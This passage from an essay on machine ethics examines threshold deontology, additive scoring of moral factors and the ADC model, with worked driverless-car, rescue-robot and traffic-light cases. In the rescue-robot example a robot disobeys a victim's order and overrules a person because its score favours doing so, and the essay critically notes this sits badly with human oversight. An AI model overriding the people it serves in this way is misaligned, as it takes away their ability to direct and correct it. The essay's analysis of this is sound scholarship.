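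Alexander's basic worry, as Michael Moore (2018) describes it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, is that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary. Deontologists would be adding them only to escape counterexamples, when nothing in their theory calls for them. One could reply that many useful boundaries are arbitrary. The law needs a minimum driving age, even though no one becomes a safe driver on a particular birthday. That reply justifies setting some threshold, but it doesn't help us choose between twenty and two hundred, and a machine would need an actual number.

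Cook, in a thesis defending a similar position called moderate deontology, tries to answer two objections: that the threshold is arbitrary, and that the position is a form of pluralism, in which duties and outcomes are weighed against each other. The worry about pluralism is a good one, because ordinary weighing can also produce a threshold. If each life saved counts for 1 and the ban on pushing people counts for 20, the threshold falls at about twenty lives. To hold a distinct view, a threshold deontologist seems to need to claim that, below the threshold, the lives have no bearing on whether the controller may push. It is hard to see why nineteen deaths should have no bearing if twenty are decisive.

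### Ross's weighing by judgement

The British philosopher W. D. Ross was a pluralist who thought we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, helping others and not harming them. He called them prima facie duties because each settles what we should do only if no stronger duty opposes it. In *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, Skelton (2024) quotes the philosopher A. C. Ewing, who considered this idea one of the twentieth century's most important discoveries in moral philosophy.

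In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross argues that breaking a promise to relieve another person's distress can be right because relieving distress is "more of a duty" in the circumstances, not because it produces more good. If keeping the promise and helping someone else would do exactly the same amount of good, Ross would keep the promise. So a promise has some weight beyond its consequences, although a serious enough need can outweigh it.

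Ross offered no formula for weighing duties. In a passage quoted in *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, an online summary, he says that he must study the situation until he forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the others. One rule of thumb is that not harming people usually matters more than helping them, which favours leaving the man on the footbridge alone. Having fifty lives at stake might reverse that judgement, and so might learning that the man sabotaged the tram. The controller's hatred would not, because Ross thought duty concerns what we do, not our motives.

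Ross's approach can handle all 36 versions of the tram case, but two careful people could apply it and still disagree about most of them. An inspector who thinks the controller weighed her duties badly can offer only a different opinion. An engineer could train a system on the verdicts of people who weigh duties well, but might then be unable to explain how the system weighs them.

### Adding up the scores

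The additive rule replaces this judgement with arithmetic. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states it for considerations that are either present or absent. Each consideration xᵢ has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Its weight wᵢ is positive if it favours the act, negative if it counts against it, and further from zero the more it matters. A person may do the act if

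w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0.

The same formula works with scores that come in degrees. The ADC model's proposed score for machines is a weighted sum of this kind.

For the tram case, we could invent the following score:

S = 2a + 10d + c + 3s

The controller's aim, a, is 1 if she wants to save people and −1 if she wants to kill. The means, d, is 0 for the lever and −1 for a push. The consequences, c, are the number of people saved minus the one who dies. The value of s is 1 if the victim is the saboteur and 0 if he is a bystander. The controller may act if S is above zero. In the table, which compares the results with those of the other rules, a bad act counts as forbidden. The lexical and threshold rules depend only on the duty not to use a person and the number saved, and the threshold is twenty.

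| Version | Conjunctive | Lexical | Threshold | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, saves five, good aim | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted (6) |
| Lever, saves five, hatred | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted (2) |
| Pushes bystander, saves five, good aim | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden (−4) |
| Pushes bystander, saves fifty, good aim | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted (41) |
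| Pushes saboteur, saves fifty, hatred | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless he has forfeited his claim | Permitted | Permitted (40) |

Ross has no column because his approach has nothing to calculate.

The additive rule produces thresholds of its own. With these weights, a well-meaning controller may push a bystander to save ten people but not nine, while a hateful one may do so only to save at least fourteen. Hatred raises the threshold by four lives whether she pushes the victim or pulls a lever, and whether or not the victim is innocent. The rule's central assumption is that each factor makes the same difference whatever the others are.

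If the assumption is true, we need only seven numbers to score all 36 versions of the tram case, one for the base version and one for each of the six possible changes to it. Without some such assumption, we would need a separate number for every version.

### The additive fallacy

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued that philosophers often rely on this assumption without noticing. He mainly criticised James Rachels's argument about euthanasia. Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One drowns him, while the other finds the cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems to have acted worse than the other, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and therefore cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

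This follows only if the difference between killing and letting die has the same effect everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan pointed out that we could find another pair of cases in which killing seems far worse, such as killing a cousin to save one's own leg and letting him die because rescuing him would mean losing the leg. If one pair of cases could settle the matter, the two pairs together would show that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why the factors should be added instead of, say, multiplied. If they were multiplied, a factor could matter a lot in one case and not at all in another where a different factor is zero.

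The trolley cases rely on the same type of comparison. The switch and footbridge cases, where the victim is a bystander, don't show how much shoving matters when the victim is the saboteur. Keeling, who defended the use of trolley cases in his earlier paper, notes here that additivity would justify this method of changing one factor at a time.

Frances Kamm calls the alternative the Principle of Contextual Interaction, which says that a property's moral effect can depend on its context. For instance, someone might think that pushing a bystander into a tram's path is much worse than diverting the tram towards him, but that the difference hardly matters if the victim is the saboteur. The invented score cannot represent this opinion because it deducts ten points for a push whoever is pushed.

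Two other well-known ideas in philosophy would also rule out simple addition, each for a different reason. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that there are "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of mediocre footballers who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists. For Moore, each part keeps the same value wherever it occurs, and the combination adds or removes value.

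Jonathan Dancy thinks that the contribution of the part itself can change. On this view, which he calls holism about reasons, a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Keeling takes an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which a man deciding whether to go for a run might be put off by heat or by rain, but less by both together, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. In a moral case, someone's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but if the act is torturing an animal, the enjoyment makes it worse. Dancy would say that the enjoyment here counts against the act. Moore could say that the pleasure is still good in itself, but that the whole formed by the pleasure and the cruelty is bad.

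Dancy's holism is one of the motives for moral particularism, the view that an act's moral status depends on its particular combination of features and not on principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists think that exceptions to principles are common and often have exceptions themselves. Holism alone does not imply particularism, because a feature's effect can vary according to a rule. For example, there could be a principle that enjoyment makes an act of helping better and an act of harming worse.

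### When can rescaling rescue the sum?

Suppose people rate the acceptability of four situations from 1 to 9, and give these answers:

| | With enjoyment | Without enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 9 | 7 |
| Harming | 1 | 3 |

Enjoyment adds two points to the rating for helping and subtracts two from the rating for harming. An additive score cannot reproduce this, because it would give enjoyment the same effect in both rows, and 9 − 7 does not equal 1 − 3. The average rating is 5 both with and without enjoyment, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that enjoyment has no effect, although it changes every rating in the table.

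No rescaling can make these ratings additive, because the problem is their order and not the sizes of the gaps between them. People may use the numbers unevenly, so that the step from 7 to 9 is really larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 3. We could try to correct for this by replacing each rating r with a new number f(r), with higher ratings still getting higher numbers. But additivity would require f(9) − f(7) to equal f(1) − f(3), and the first is always positive while the second is always negative.

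If enjoyment always improves the rating, but by different amounts, changing the scale can remove the interaction. Suppose helping gets 8 with enjoyment and 4 without, while harming gets 2 with enjoyment and 1 without. Enjoyment adds four points to helping but only one to harming. If we take logarithms to base 2, the ratings become 3, 2, 1 and 0, and enjoyment adds one point in both cases. The interaction has disappeared, so it may have come from how people use rating scales rather than from their moral views.

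Multi-attribute utility theory, which analysts use to score options that differ in several respects, has a name for the condition that separates the two examples. Preference independence means that the ranking of the levels of one factor does not depend on the level of another. Someone looking for a flat has it if she prefers a lower rent however far the flat is from her work. For levels a and b of one factor, and levels c and d of another, the condition is

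(a, c) ≥ (b, c) if and only if (a, d) ≥ (b, d)

where "≥" means "is at least as good as". Keeling gives the same condition under the name of separability. An additive score needs it because the contributions of c and d cancel out on each side, which leaves only a comparison between a and b. In the first set of ratings, enjoyment fails the condition, since it is better than no enjoyment in one row and worse in the other. Helping passes, since it beats harming in both columns. So a factor can be safe to rank on its own even though the factor next to it is not.

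Preference independence is necessary for an additive score, but not always enough. With two factors that each have two levels, any ratings that meet this condition can be rescaled into a sum. Larger tables of ratings have to satisfy further conditions, and with three or more factors, independence has to hold for groups of factors as well as single ones.

An effect that shrinks to nothing also breaks the condition. Suppose an act of helping gets 9 if the motive is good, and every other combination of motive and act gets 3. A good motive then raises the rating for helping but not for harming. Rescaling cannot fix this, because f(9) − f(3) is positive and f(3) − f(3) is zero. We would expect these ratings from someone who uses the conjunctive rule and regards all failures as equally bad, so a sum of scores for motive and act cannot reproduce that person's ratings, whatever the weights.

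Additive scoring also requires that the factors can vary separately and that no fact is counted twice. Telling a lie involves intending to deceive someone, so a machine that deducts points for the lie under the act factor and for the intention to deceive under the agent factor has counted the same thing twice. We can't check the second deduction by looking at a lie without the intention, because there are no such lies. Brown gives an extreme example of double counting. The statement "X and X" is just X, but if we add the values of its two halves, X is worth twice as much as itself, which is possible only if X is worth nothing.

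### Can finer descriptions save the additive rule?

Defenders of the additive rule can reply that it fails only when we have picked the wrong factors. According to Keeling, Roger Crisp, Joshua Gert and Shyam Nair have all suggested versions of the idea that ultimate reasons add up even if derivative ones do not. Keeling illustrates this with a bomb that goes off if one of two switches moves but not if both do. Two villains are each heading for a different switch. We should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, and no pair of weights for the two villains can produce that answer. But the villains are only derivative reasons to panic. The ultimate reason is that the bomb will go off, and that reason doesn't raise the same problem.

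Graham Oddie applied a similar idea to a view that Brown attributes to Kant. On this view, happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, so virtue and happiness cannot be added together. The ratings for helping and harming have the same pattern. Oddie replaced happiness with whether people get what they deserve, as a virtuous person does when happy and a vicious person does when unhappy. Getting what one deserves is always an improvement, so this factor can be added to virtue.

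We can do the same with the ratings by asking whether the person's attitude fits the act. It fits when the person enjoys helping or does not enjoy harming.

| | Fitting attitude | Unfitting attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 9 | 7 |
| Harming | 3 | 1 |

Now helping adds six points in both columns, and a fitting attitude adds two points in both rows. The ratings are perfectly additive.

For a machine, the gain is smaller than it looks. Nobody can tell whether an attitude is fitting without first finding out both what the person did and whether they enjoyed it. If we write h = 1 for helping and −1 for harming, and e = 1 for enjoyment and −1 for its absence, the rating is

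5 + 3h + (h × e).

The product h × e, which is the fitting attitude, is what a statistician would call an interaction between helping and enjoyment. Redescribing the factors has moved the interaction from the rule into the definition of one of its inputs. That may be worth doing because people can understand and argue about whether an attitude fits an act, but the programmer still has to know how enjoyment and harming interact.

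If we are free to redescribe the factors after seeing the ratings, we can make almost any ratings fit an additive rule, and the claim that moral factors add up no longer predicts much. Brown shows that, for any values we give to complete situations, we can find parts whose values add up to them. For the four ratings above, his formula gives −7/3 to the fact that a case is not one of helping with enjoyment, −1/3 to its not being helping without enjoyment, 17/3 to its not being harming with enjoyment, and 11/3 to its not being harming without enjoyment. The last three facts are true of helping with enjoyment, and their values add up to its rating of 9.

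Brown concludes that additivity is a non-issue when the parts are propositions like these, since it places no limits on how we value complete situations. He is right about the mathematics, but machine builders care about additivity because it might let them use fewer numbers. Brown's method needs four numbers to reproduce four ratings, so it is no shorter than a list of the ratings, and it cannot predict the rating of a fifth situation. A fairer test of the additive rule would be to fix the factor descriptions and weights using some cases, then check whether they give the right answers for others.

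Oddie's method is less permissive because it requires factors that can vary independently. Brown reports that it cannot accommodate a view on which virtue combined with happiness is best and the other three combinations are equally good. The conjunctive ratings have the same pattern, so in the two-by-two case even redescription cannot turn them into a sum of two independent factors. Brown thinks that Oddie's restriction is arbitrary. For example, if there were exactly five morally different situations, there would be no way to divide them into independent factors, because five is prime.

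### Scores and verdicts

A machine might only need to decide whether to permit an act, not rate it. In that case it can compare the sum with a cutoff, which lets it imitate the conjunctive rule, as a sum alone cannot. For example, if a good motive and a good act each score 1 and a bad one scores −1, the total is above zero only when both are good.

Keeling argues that this creates a new problem. In some cases, two reasons are enough only when they occur together. He suggests that a witness should testify against a defendant only if the testimony is both honest and just. In other cases, either reason is enough by itself. If someone has promised her grandmother to give money to the homeless and then meets a homeless person, her promise and the kindness of giving are each enough reason to give.

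Suppose exactly one of the two reasons is present, so that its weight counts for the act and the weight of the missing one counts against it. Whichever reason is missing, the total must fall on the "no" side if both reasons are necessary, and on the "yes" side if either is sufficient. The two possible totals, w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁, add up to zero, so they can be on the same side of the cutoff only if both are zero. In that case, if a total of zero counts as a pass, the rule gets the grandmother case right and the witness case wrong; otherwise it does the reverse.

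An engineer would probably respond by moving the cutoff away from zero. Keeling considers this and rejects it. He is arguing against philosophers who think that the balance of reasons alone determines what we should do, and a movable cutoff conflicts with their view because something other than the reasons would be deciding the case. An engineer isn't committed to that view, but she would need a high cutoff for the witness and a low one for the gift, and would have to explain the difference, much as Michael Moore has to explain his threshold.

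The ratings for helping and harming show that the weight an additive rule should give to enjoyment depends on the cutoff. If an act needs a rating of at least 5 to pass, helping always passes and harming never does, so the machine can ignore enjoyment. If it needs at least 8, only helping with enjoyment passes, so enjoyment must have a positive weight. If it needs at least 2, everything passes except harming with enjoyment, so enjoyment must have a negative weight. An additive rule can give the right verdicts at any one of these cutoffs, but no single set of weights works for all three. A designer who tunes the weights for one cutoff and later raises or lowers it may therefore have to change the weights too.

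An additive rule can't reproduce some patterns of judgement, whatever its weights and cutoff. If Horty's runner should go out when it is both hot and rainy, or when it is neither, but not when it is only one of these, then w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂ must both reach the cutoff. They add up to zero, so the cutoff can't be above zero. But w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ must both fall below the cutoff, and they also add up to zero, so the cutoff must be above zero. An additive rule can produce these judgements only if it has another input, such as how uncomfortable the run would be.

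## How would the Agent-Deed-Consequence model work in a machine?

Supporters of the ADC model now propose it as a design for machines as well as a theory of human judgement. They have published several versions of the rule for combining its three components, and a machine using one would sometimes permit an act that a machine using another would forbid.

### From snap judgements to software

Psychologists can invent cases that draw out utilitarian intuitions and others that draw out Kantian ones. Dubljević and Racine (2014), in *The ADC of moral judgment*, explained this by "attribute substitution", or answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, an employer who wonders whether an applicant would be good at a job may instead judge whether the applicant interviews well. According to Pragmatic Health Ethics' *The ADC of Moral Judgment*, a web page about the project, the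 hard question in ethics is whether someone deserves praise or blame overall, and people replace it with three easier ones: whether the person is virtuous or vicious, whether the deed is right or wrong, and whether the consequences are good or bad.

People use a different mental shortcut to answer each question. They compare the agent with a role model, analyse the action and tally the results, then quickly combine the answers into an intuitive verdict. Someone who hears that the controller diverted the tram out of hatred might judge the controller "vicious", the action "acceptable" and the results "good", and approve with some unease.

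Dubljević and Racine first offered the model to make sense of psychological data and to help with discussions in which people's intuitions were deadlocked. In a 2018 news release from North Carolina State University, where he works, Dubljević said that frameworks like the ADC model could underpin AI systems and self-driving cars, and that he was working on this (NC State, 2018).

*Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper about moral judgement in driving simulations, points to the practical advantages of dividing a judgement into separate components when modelling artificial agents. The model might appeal to engineers because three modules are easier to write, test and repair than one large one. But attribute substitution works for people because they find the three replacement questions easy. A person who watches a driver mount the pavement and aim at a crowd knows at once that the driver is vicious.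 A machine lacks this intuition, so somebody has to build a substitute for it.

### Five attackers in a truck

Dubljević (2020) made the first detailed proposal for such a machine in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*. He argued against designing driverless cars to be either "selfish", protecting passengers and their property at all costs, or utilitarian, minimising the number of deaths.

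Dubljević imagined five terrorists in a truck who ram pedestrians and drive head-on at driverless cars. Each car that meets the truck can either collide with it or swerve and kill one pedestrian. A selfish car calculates one death either way, but $20,000 of damage from hitting the truck and only $100 from hitting the pedestrian, so it hits the pedestrian. A utilitarian car compares five deaths from a collision with one from swerving, and also hits the pedestrian. The truck then meets the next car, which repeats the calculation. Attackers who know how the cars choose can therefore use them to kill pedestrians. The example has a precedent in Nice, where in 2016 a man drove a cargo truck through crowds for almost two kilometres, killing 86 people and injuring 458.

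Cars using the ADC model would also begin by trying to avoid all casualties. But they would record that this truck kept breaking the law in ways that endangered lives, and would transmit that information to other vehicles. Once the system had tagged the truck as negative, the cars would change their behaviour:

- Cars with nobody on board would stop swerving out of the truck's way if swerving meant breaking the law.
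- Cars with passengers would no longer let the lives of the five attackers outweigh the life of a pedestrian.
- Empty cars might form a roadblock, because stopping the killing matters far more than disrupting traffic.

Dubljević proposed assigning the tags by adapting Identification Friend or Foe, a military technology that uses transponders to classify vehicles and aircraft as friends, enemies, neutral or unknown. On the road, people who appeared to be obeying the law would be friends (A+), those breaking it harmlessly would be neutral or unknown (A?), and those doing considerable harm, for instance by ramming pedestrians or fleeing after a collision, would be enemies (A−). The cars might need to detain enemies, harmlessly if possible. Another tag would identify vehicles that had malfunctioned. Every vehicle, driverless or not, would have to carry a transponder, and the scheme would depend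 on the tags being correct.

### Who is the agent?

"Agent" has an odd meaning in this example. When an empty car could swerve, Dubljević says its algorithm would find both [A−] and [D−] unacceptable. The [A−] refers to the attackers, but the [D−] refers to the car's illegal swerve. The model is meant to judge a single act, but here it combines the agent from one act with the deed from another.

If we are judging the car's choice, the agent is the car, or whoever designed it, and the attackers are among the people it might hit. Tagging them as enemies reduces how much their lives count in that choice. So the tag represents the status of the people affected, and the attackers are like the saboteur on the side track. A bad agent in the ordinary sense would be a car whose programmer had a grudge against the truck's owner and had told it to ram his vehicles, which the tag on the truck would not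 show.

Dubljević doesn't say how much less an attacker's life should count. Five attackers would outweigh one pedestrian unless each attacker's life counted for no more than a fifth of the pedestrian's. With fifty attackers in a convoy, the limit would be a fiftieth. A large enough group would therefore outweigh the pedestrian at any fixed value above zero. If the designer set the value at zero, the car would have no reason to spare the attackers even when it could do so without harming anyone else.

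The example is also rather unfair to utilitarians. A utilitarian car whose algorithm counted more than the harm from the next collision would include the people the truck was about to kill, and would rank letting it through as the worst option. Dubljević accepts in a footnote that a more complex utilitarian algorithm might do better, but knows of no work on utilitarian vehicles that takes malicious intent seriously. If malice matters only because malicious people are likely to do more harm, it is evidence about consequences, and even Scanlon allowed it that role.

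We can test whether the tag does anything more by removing the future harm. Suppose the truck has crashed and caught fire with the five attackers inside, and a pedestrian is lying injured on the other side of the road. A driverless fire engine has time to save either the five or the one. A machine that only counted lives would go to the truck, however far ahead it predicted, while one that used Dubljević's tags might go to the pedestrian. People will disagree about which is right, but unlike the original example, this case tests how the machine values an attacker's life.

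### Can anyone program an intention?

Dubljević anticipated the objection that a computer cannot model moral understanding. He writes that "one doesn't" program duties and intentions, and that a car needs only functional equivalents, which play a similar part in its decisions. Driverless cars already have an equivalent of the deed component, because they follow traffic law. For consequences, he suggests using facial recognition to limit how many people a collision would hurt. The tags would stand in for the evaluation of agents. He leaves open whether engineers should encode the model with explicit rules, a neural network or a mixture, though he favours combining programmed rules with machine learning because rules a system learns for itself are hard to inspect.

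This is a good reply for the deed component, because a car can stop at a red light without respecting the law. It is less convincing for the agent component. Dubljević's tags work like a short criminal record: they record dangerous conduct, which is only loosely connected to character. A driver who has a seizure and hits people waiting for a bus has done considerable harm, so he would count as an enemy under the same definition as a terrorist. A paramedic who speeds to an accident in her own car would count as neutral or unknown, however admirable her reasons.

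Another objection is that countries will never agree on one model of moral judgement. Dubljević replied that countries also disagree on which side of the road to drive on, and people still manage to drive abroad. He thought the ADC model would reduce disagreement within a country, because it draws on the intuitions behind three moral theories instead of requiring everyone to accept one. He cited the German ethics code for automated driving, whose drafters disagreed a lot in discussion but reached consensus on most practical questions.

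Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, as long as everybody nearby does the same. The choice between protecting pedestrians and passengers is different, because people can reasonably object to it even if every car follows the same rule. Agreeing that character, deeds and consequences all matter leaves most of the dispute unresolved. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept the list but give nearly all the weight to different items, so a manufacturer would still have to decide whose weights to use.

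Dubljević also considered whether rare terrorist attacks justify fitting transponders to every vehicle. He argued that the transponders would have everyday uses, such as automatically reporting hit-and-run drivers to the police. His other example was a lorry stalled on a country road where a centre line forbids overtaking. He said that utilitarian cars would queue behind it indefinitely, since nobody's life is in danger. Cars using the ADC model would receive the lorry's malfunction signal and cross the line if this would cause no immediate harm. An empty car might offer the people in the lorry a lift to the next town.

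No serious utilitarian thinks that only deaths matter, and a utilitarian car that gave any weight to wasted time would overtake too. The lorry is still a useful example of how the ADC model is supposed to allow breaking a minor rule for good reasons and with good results.

### Four versions of the rule

In the notation of the 2020 paper, the overtaking car has a good agent, a bad deed and good consequences. Dubljević gives the verdict on that combination as

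[A+][D−][C+] = [MJ+]

where MJ stands for moral judgement. He credits such formulas to Dubljević and Racine (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Meets Normative and Empirical Reality*, an article about whether technologies that act on the brain could make people more moral.

Pflanzer, Traylor and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in human–AI teaming*, a paper that Dubljević co-wrote, describe the model differently. They write that a judgement is positive if all three components are positive, and negative if "some or all" are negative. This is a conjunctive rule, like Aquinas's, and it gives a negative verdict on the overtaking car. A few pages later, they propose that a machine should calculate a weighted sum:

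M = (A × W_A) + (D × W_D) + (C × W_C)

Here M is the moral value of a proposed action. The machine assigns the scores A, D and C, each from 1 to 5. The programmer or user chooses the weights W_A, W_D and W_C, which add up to 1. M is therefore a weighted average of the scores, and the best proposal is the one whose M is closest to 5.

A later paper, *Morality on the road*, makes a more cautious claim. A careful ambulance driver who gets a burned patient to hospital in time is good on all three components, and people will find the situation acceptable. A terrorist who kills pedestrians with his vehicle is bad on all three, and people will find that unacceptable. When the components conflict, acceptability is harder to rate.

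| Source | Rule | Good agent, bad deed, good consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Dubljević | [A+][D−][C+] = [MJ+] | Positive |
| Pflanzer and colleagues, in words | Positive if all three are positive, negative if some or all are negative | Negative |
| Pflanzer and colleagues, as a formula | Weighted sum | Depends on the scores and weights |
| *Morality on the road* | Acceptable if all three are positive, unacceptable if all three are negative | Hard to rate |

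One could try to reconcile these by reading "some or all" loosely, to mean that negative components make the judgement less favourable. *Goodness behind a wheel* says roughly this, claiming only that positive components typically lead to more favourable judgements and negative ones to less favourable ones. That is plausible, but almost every rule for combining the factors would satisfy it, so an engineer could not derive a program from it.

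The formula also lacks a pass mark, because it was designed to rank proposals. Suppose we add one by giving 5 to every good component and 1 to every bad one, and permitting an act if M is above 3. Pflanzer and colleagues use two sets of weights in their example. With weights of 0.3 for the agent, 0.3 for the deed and 0.4 for the consequences, any two good components outweigh one bad one, so the overtaking car gets 3.8 and may overtake. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the consequences decide every case. An act with good consequences but a bad agent and a bad deed gets 3.4, while one with bad consequences but a good agent and a good deed gets 2.6. So a fairly small change in the weights turns a majority rule into one on which only consequences matter. A pass mark of 4.5 would produce the conjunctive rule under either set of weights, and the overtaking car would have to stay behind the lorry.

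The weighted sum also leaves out two features of the theory it is based on. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) found that the components interact, which a simple sum ignores. They also found that the strength of each component's effect varied in a high-stakes situation. Dubljević's 2020 version of the model distinguishes high stakes from low, but the 2022 formula has no term for stakes. A designer could presumably give the machine one set of weights for life-threatening situations and another for everything else.

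### The collapsed building

Pflanzer and colleagues illustrate their formula with a rescue robot that finds two people in a partly collapsed building. One is conscious and in severe pain, with a leg stuck under debris. The other is free but unconscious, with a bleeding head wound. Two more victims are deeper inside, although the robot does not know this, and the rest of the building could collapse at any moment. The paper considers three ways the rescue might go.

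In scenario 1, the robot amputates without asking for consent, gives first aid and takes both people out. They recover, but the other two victims are lost. In scenario 2, the robot obtains consent before amputating, then suggests searching for more victims. The conscious person orders it to take the two of them out first. It obeys, with the same result as in scenario 1. In scenario 3, the robot obtains consent and receives the same order, but disobeys and searches anyway. It finds the other two victims, and all four survive.

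| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Deed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Consequences | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| M with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| M with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Scenario 3 scores highest with both sets of weights, and the paper concludes that a machine able to compare the three would choose to continue the search. The paper acknowledges that the scores are arbitrary examples and that the formula can only evaluate proposals, so something else has to generate them.

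Some of the scores are strange even as examples. Amputating someone's leg gets 4 as a deed whether or not the person consents. The deed gets 4 in scenario 2 because the robot had consent but did not save more people. That failure already lowered the consequence score, so the example counts it twice. Obedience goes into the agent score, though most people would probably call disobeying an order a deed.

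The calculations below, which are not in the paper, use its published numbers to check how much the result depends on the choices behind it.

Scenario 3 is bound to beat scenario 1 if consequences have any weight, because the two are equal on everything else. Compared with scenario 2, it is one point worse on the agent and two points better on consequences, so the difference in M is

2W_C − W_A

Scenario 3 therefore wins whenever the weight on consequences is more than half the weight on the agent. Both of the paper's weightings easily meet this condition, so switching between them does not change the winner. Scenario 2 would win, by 4.4 to 4.2, if the weights were 0.6 for the agent and 0.2 each for the deed and the consequences.

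The result also depends on the scale. Pflanzer and colleagues call the scores rankings, and their example shows only that a 4 for character is worse than a 5, not by how much. Changing every agent score of 4 to a 2 keeps the scenarios in the same order on that component. But with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the change lowers scenario 3 to 3.8, below scenario 2's unchanged 3.9. With the other weights, scenario 3 wins by 4.2 to 3.6. Adding up scores makes sense only if the gaps between them are meaningful, and a ranking gives only their order.

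More worryingly, a forbidden act could score well under the formula. Suppose the trapped person is conscious and refuses the amputation, but a robot with faultless motives amputates anyway, and all four people survive. We might score this 5 for the agent, 1 for the deed and 5 for the consequences. With the first set of weights it gets 3.8, which beats the 3.6 for scenario 1. With the second set it gets 4.2, which beats scenario 2 as well. The same act would fail under the paper's conjunctive rule.

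A designer could prevent this by rejecting any proposal with a deed score of 1 before calculating the sum. If all the scores are whole numbers, raising the deed's weight above 0.8 would have a similar effect, because it would make the rule lexical, with deeds first. The other two scores can differ by at most four points each, and their combined weight would be below 0.2, so they could never make up for one point on the deed.

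The first repair seems better, because it can accommodate most of what Dubljević wanted in 2020. Crossing a line to pass a stalled lorry might score 3 as a deed, which good results could compensate for, while cutting off the leg of someone who has refused would score 1, which nothing could compensate for. But the formula does not help decide which deeds score 1, and those would then be the most important decisions.

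### What the robot could know

Scenario 3 gets its 5 for consequences because the building stayed up. The robot could not have known that the building would stay up, or that there was anyone else to find. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain of the consequences when making a decision. They suggest that people could score the consequences afterwards, or that the machine could predict them with acceptable error.

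Accounting for the chance that the search fails could change the robot's choice. Let p be the probability that the search succeeds and everyone lives. Suppose that otherwise the building falls and the consequences score 1. The expected score for consequences is then 1 + 4p. With the first set of weights, searching has an expected M of 2.8 + 1.6p, which exceeds the 3.9 for leaving only if p is above about 0.69. With the second set, p has to be above about 0.58. If the robot estimates an even chance of success, it should leave under either set, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

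In the example, the robot also scores higher when it overrules a person. Disobedience lowers its agent component by one point, which reduces M by 0.3, while the two extra survivors add 0.8. This fits badly with the paper's plan for a human moral agent to supervise the algorithm. The abstract of a manuscript version of *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* says that a human must remain in the loop to settle ethical questions, though the published abstract omits this. Designers who want the robot to obey could give disobedience a much lower score or treat it as a forbidden deed, but the conscious victim would then decide whether the other two live.

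It isn't clear what the robot's agent score measures. Pflanzer and colleagues warn that when people decide whether to trust another person, they consider benevolence and integrity as well as ability, but with machines they mainly consider ability. If people supplied the agent scores, a robot might get a 5 for character by being quick and reliable. People are also not very good at judging ability. In one experiment that the paper describes, participants followed emergency robots down routes that did not lead to an exit, although the robots had made obvious errors and there were clear signs to the real exits. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), who include one of the paper's co-authors, later expressed a more general doubt in *Responsible (use of) AI*, writing that applying ethical concepts made for humans to AI "may be fraught with problems".

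### Driving style and city traffic lights

The taxonomy of automated vehicle decisions in *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljević, 2025) gives the agent component a more natural place. It divides moral judgement in traffic into driving style (agent), compliance with traffic rules (deed) and the distribution of risk (consequences). The paper suggests different ethical settings for each.

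This avoids some of the earlier difficulties, because a car has a driving style even if it has no motives. It may follow closely or hang back, and it may let other drivers merge or shut them out. Distribution of risk is also a more practical input than outcomes, since a car has to act before the outcome is certain. For example, a car that leaves a wider gap when overtaking a cyclist moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some of the risk from the cyclist to the car's passengers and the oncoming traffic, even if nobody gets hurt.

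The three components can still overlap. Following too closely is part of a car's style, often breaks a traffic rule and increases the risk to the driver in front, so a careless engineer might count it three times. Even after the engineer has chosen a setting for each component, the car needs a rule for cases where a considerate style requires a minor offence, such as crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room.

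Daniel Shussett and Dubljević have extended the model from cars to smart-city systems. NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) gives examples such as sensors that control traffic signals or that send police when they detect a possible gunshot. Their paper expresses the ADC model in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Deontic logic adds operators such as O, for "it ought to be the case that", to ordinary logic, so that a program can represent what should be done as well as what is true.

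Dubljević's example is an AI system that controls traffic lights. If an ambulance approaches with its emergency lights flashing, the system should help it through. If some other driver has put flashing lights on his roof to get through traffic faster, the system should refuse. To invent a simple rule, let E mean that an authorised emergency vehicle is approaching, and G that its signal turns green. The rule is

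E → O(G)

which reads "if E, then it ought to be the case that G". The driver with the false lights doesn't satisfy E, so the rule gives the system no obligation to help him.

The two vehicles send the same signal to make the same request, so the example does show that a machine may need to check who is asking. The relevant check is whether the vehicle has authority, which is different from whether the driver has good intentions. An ambulance driver with authority may switch on the lights just to get home for dinner. A father may tape a flashing light to his car, without any authority, because his daughter is bleeding in the back seat. A system that checked a register of emergency vehicles would help the ambulance driver and refuse the father, while a system that evaluated character would do the reverse.

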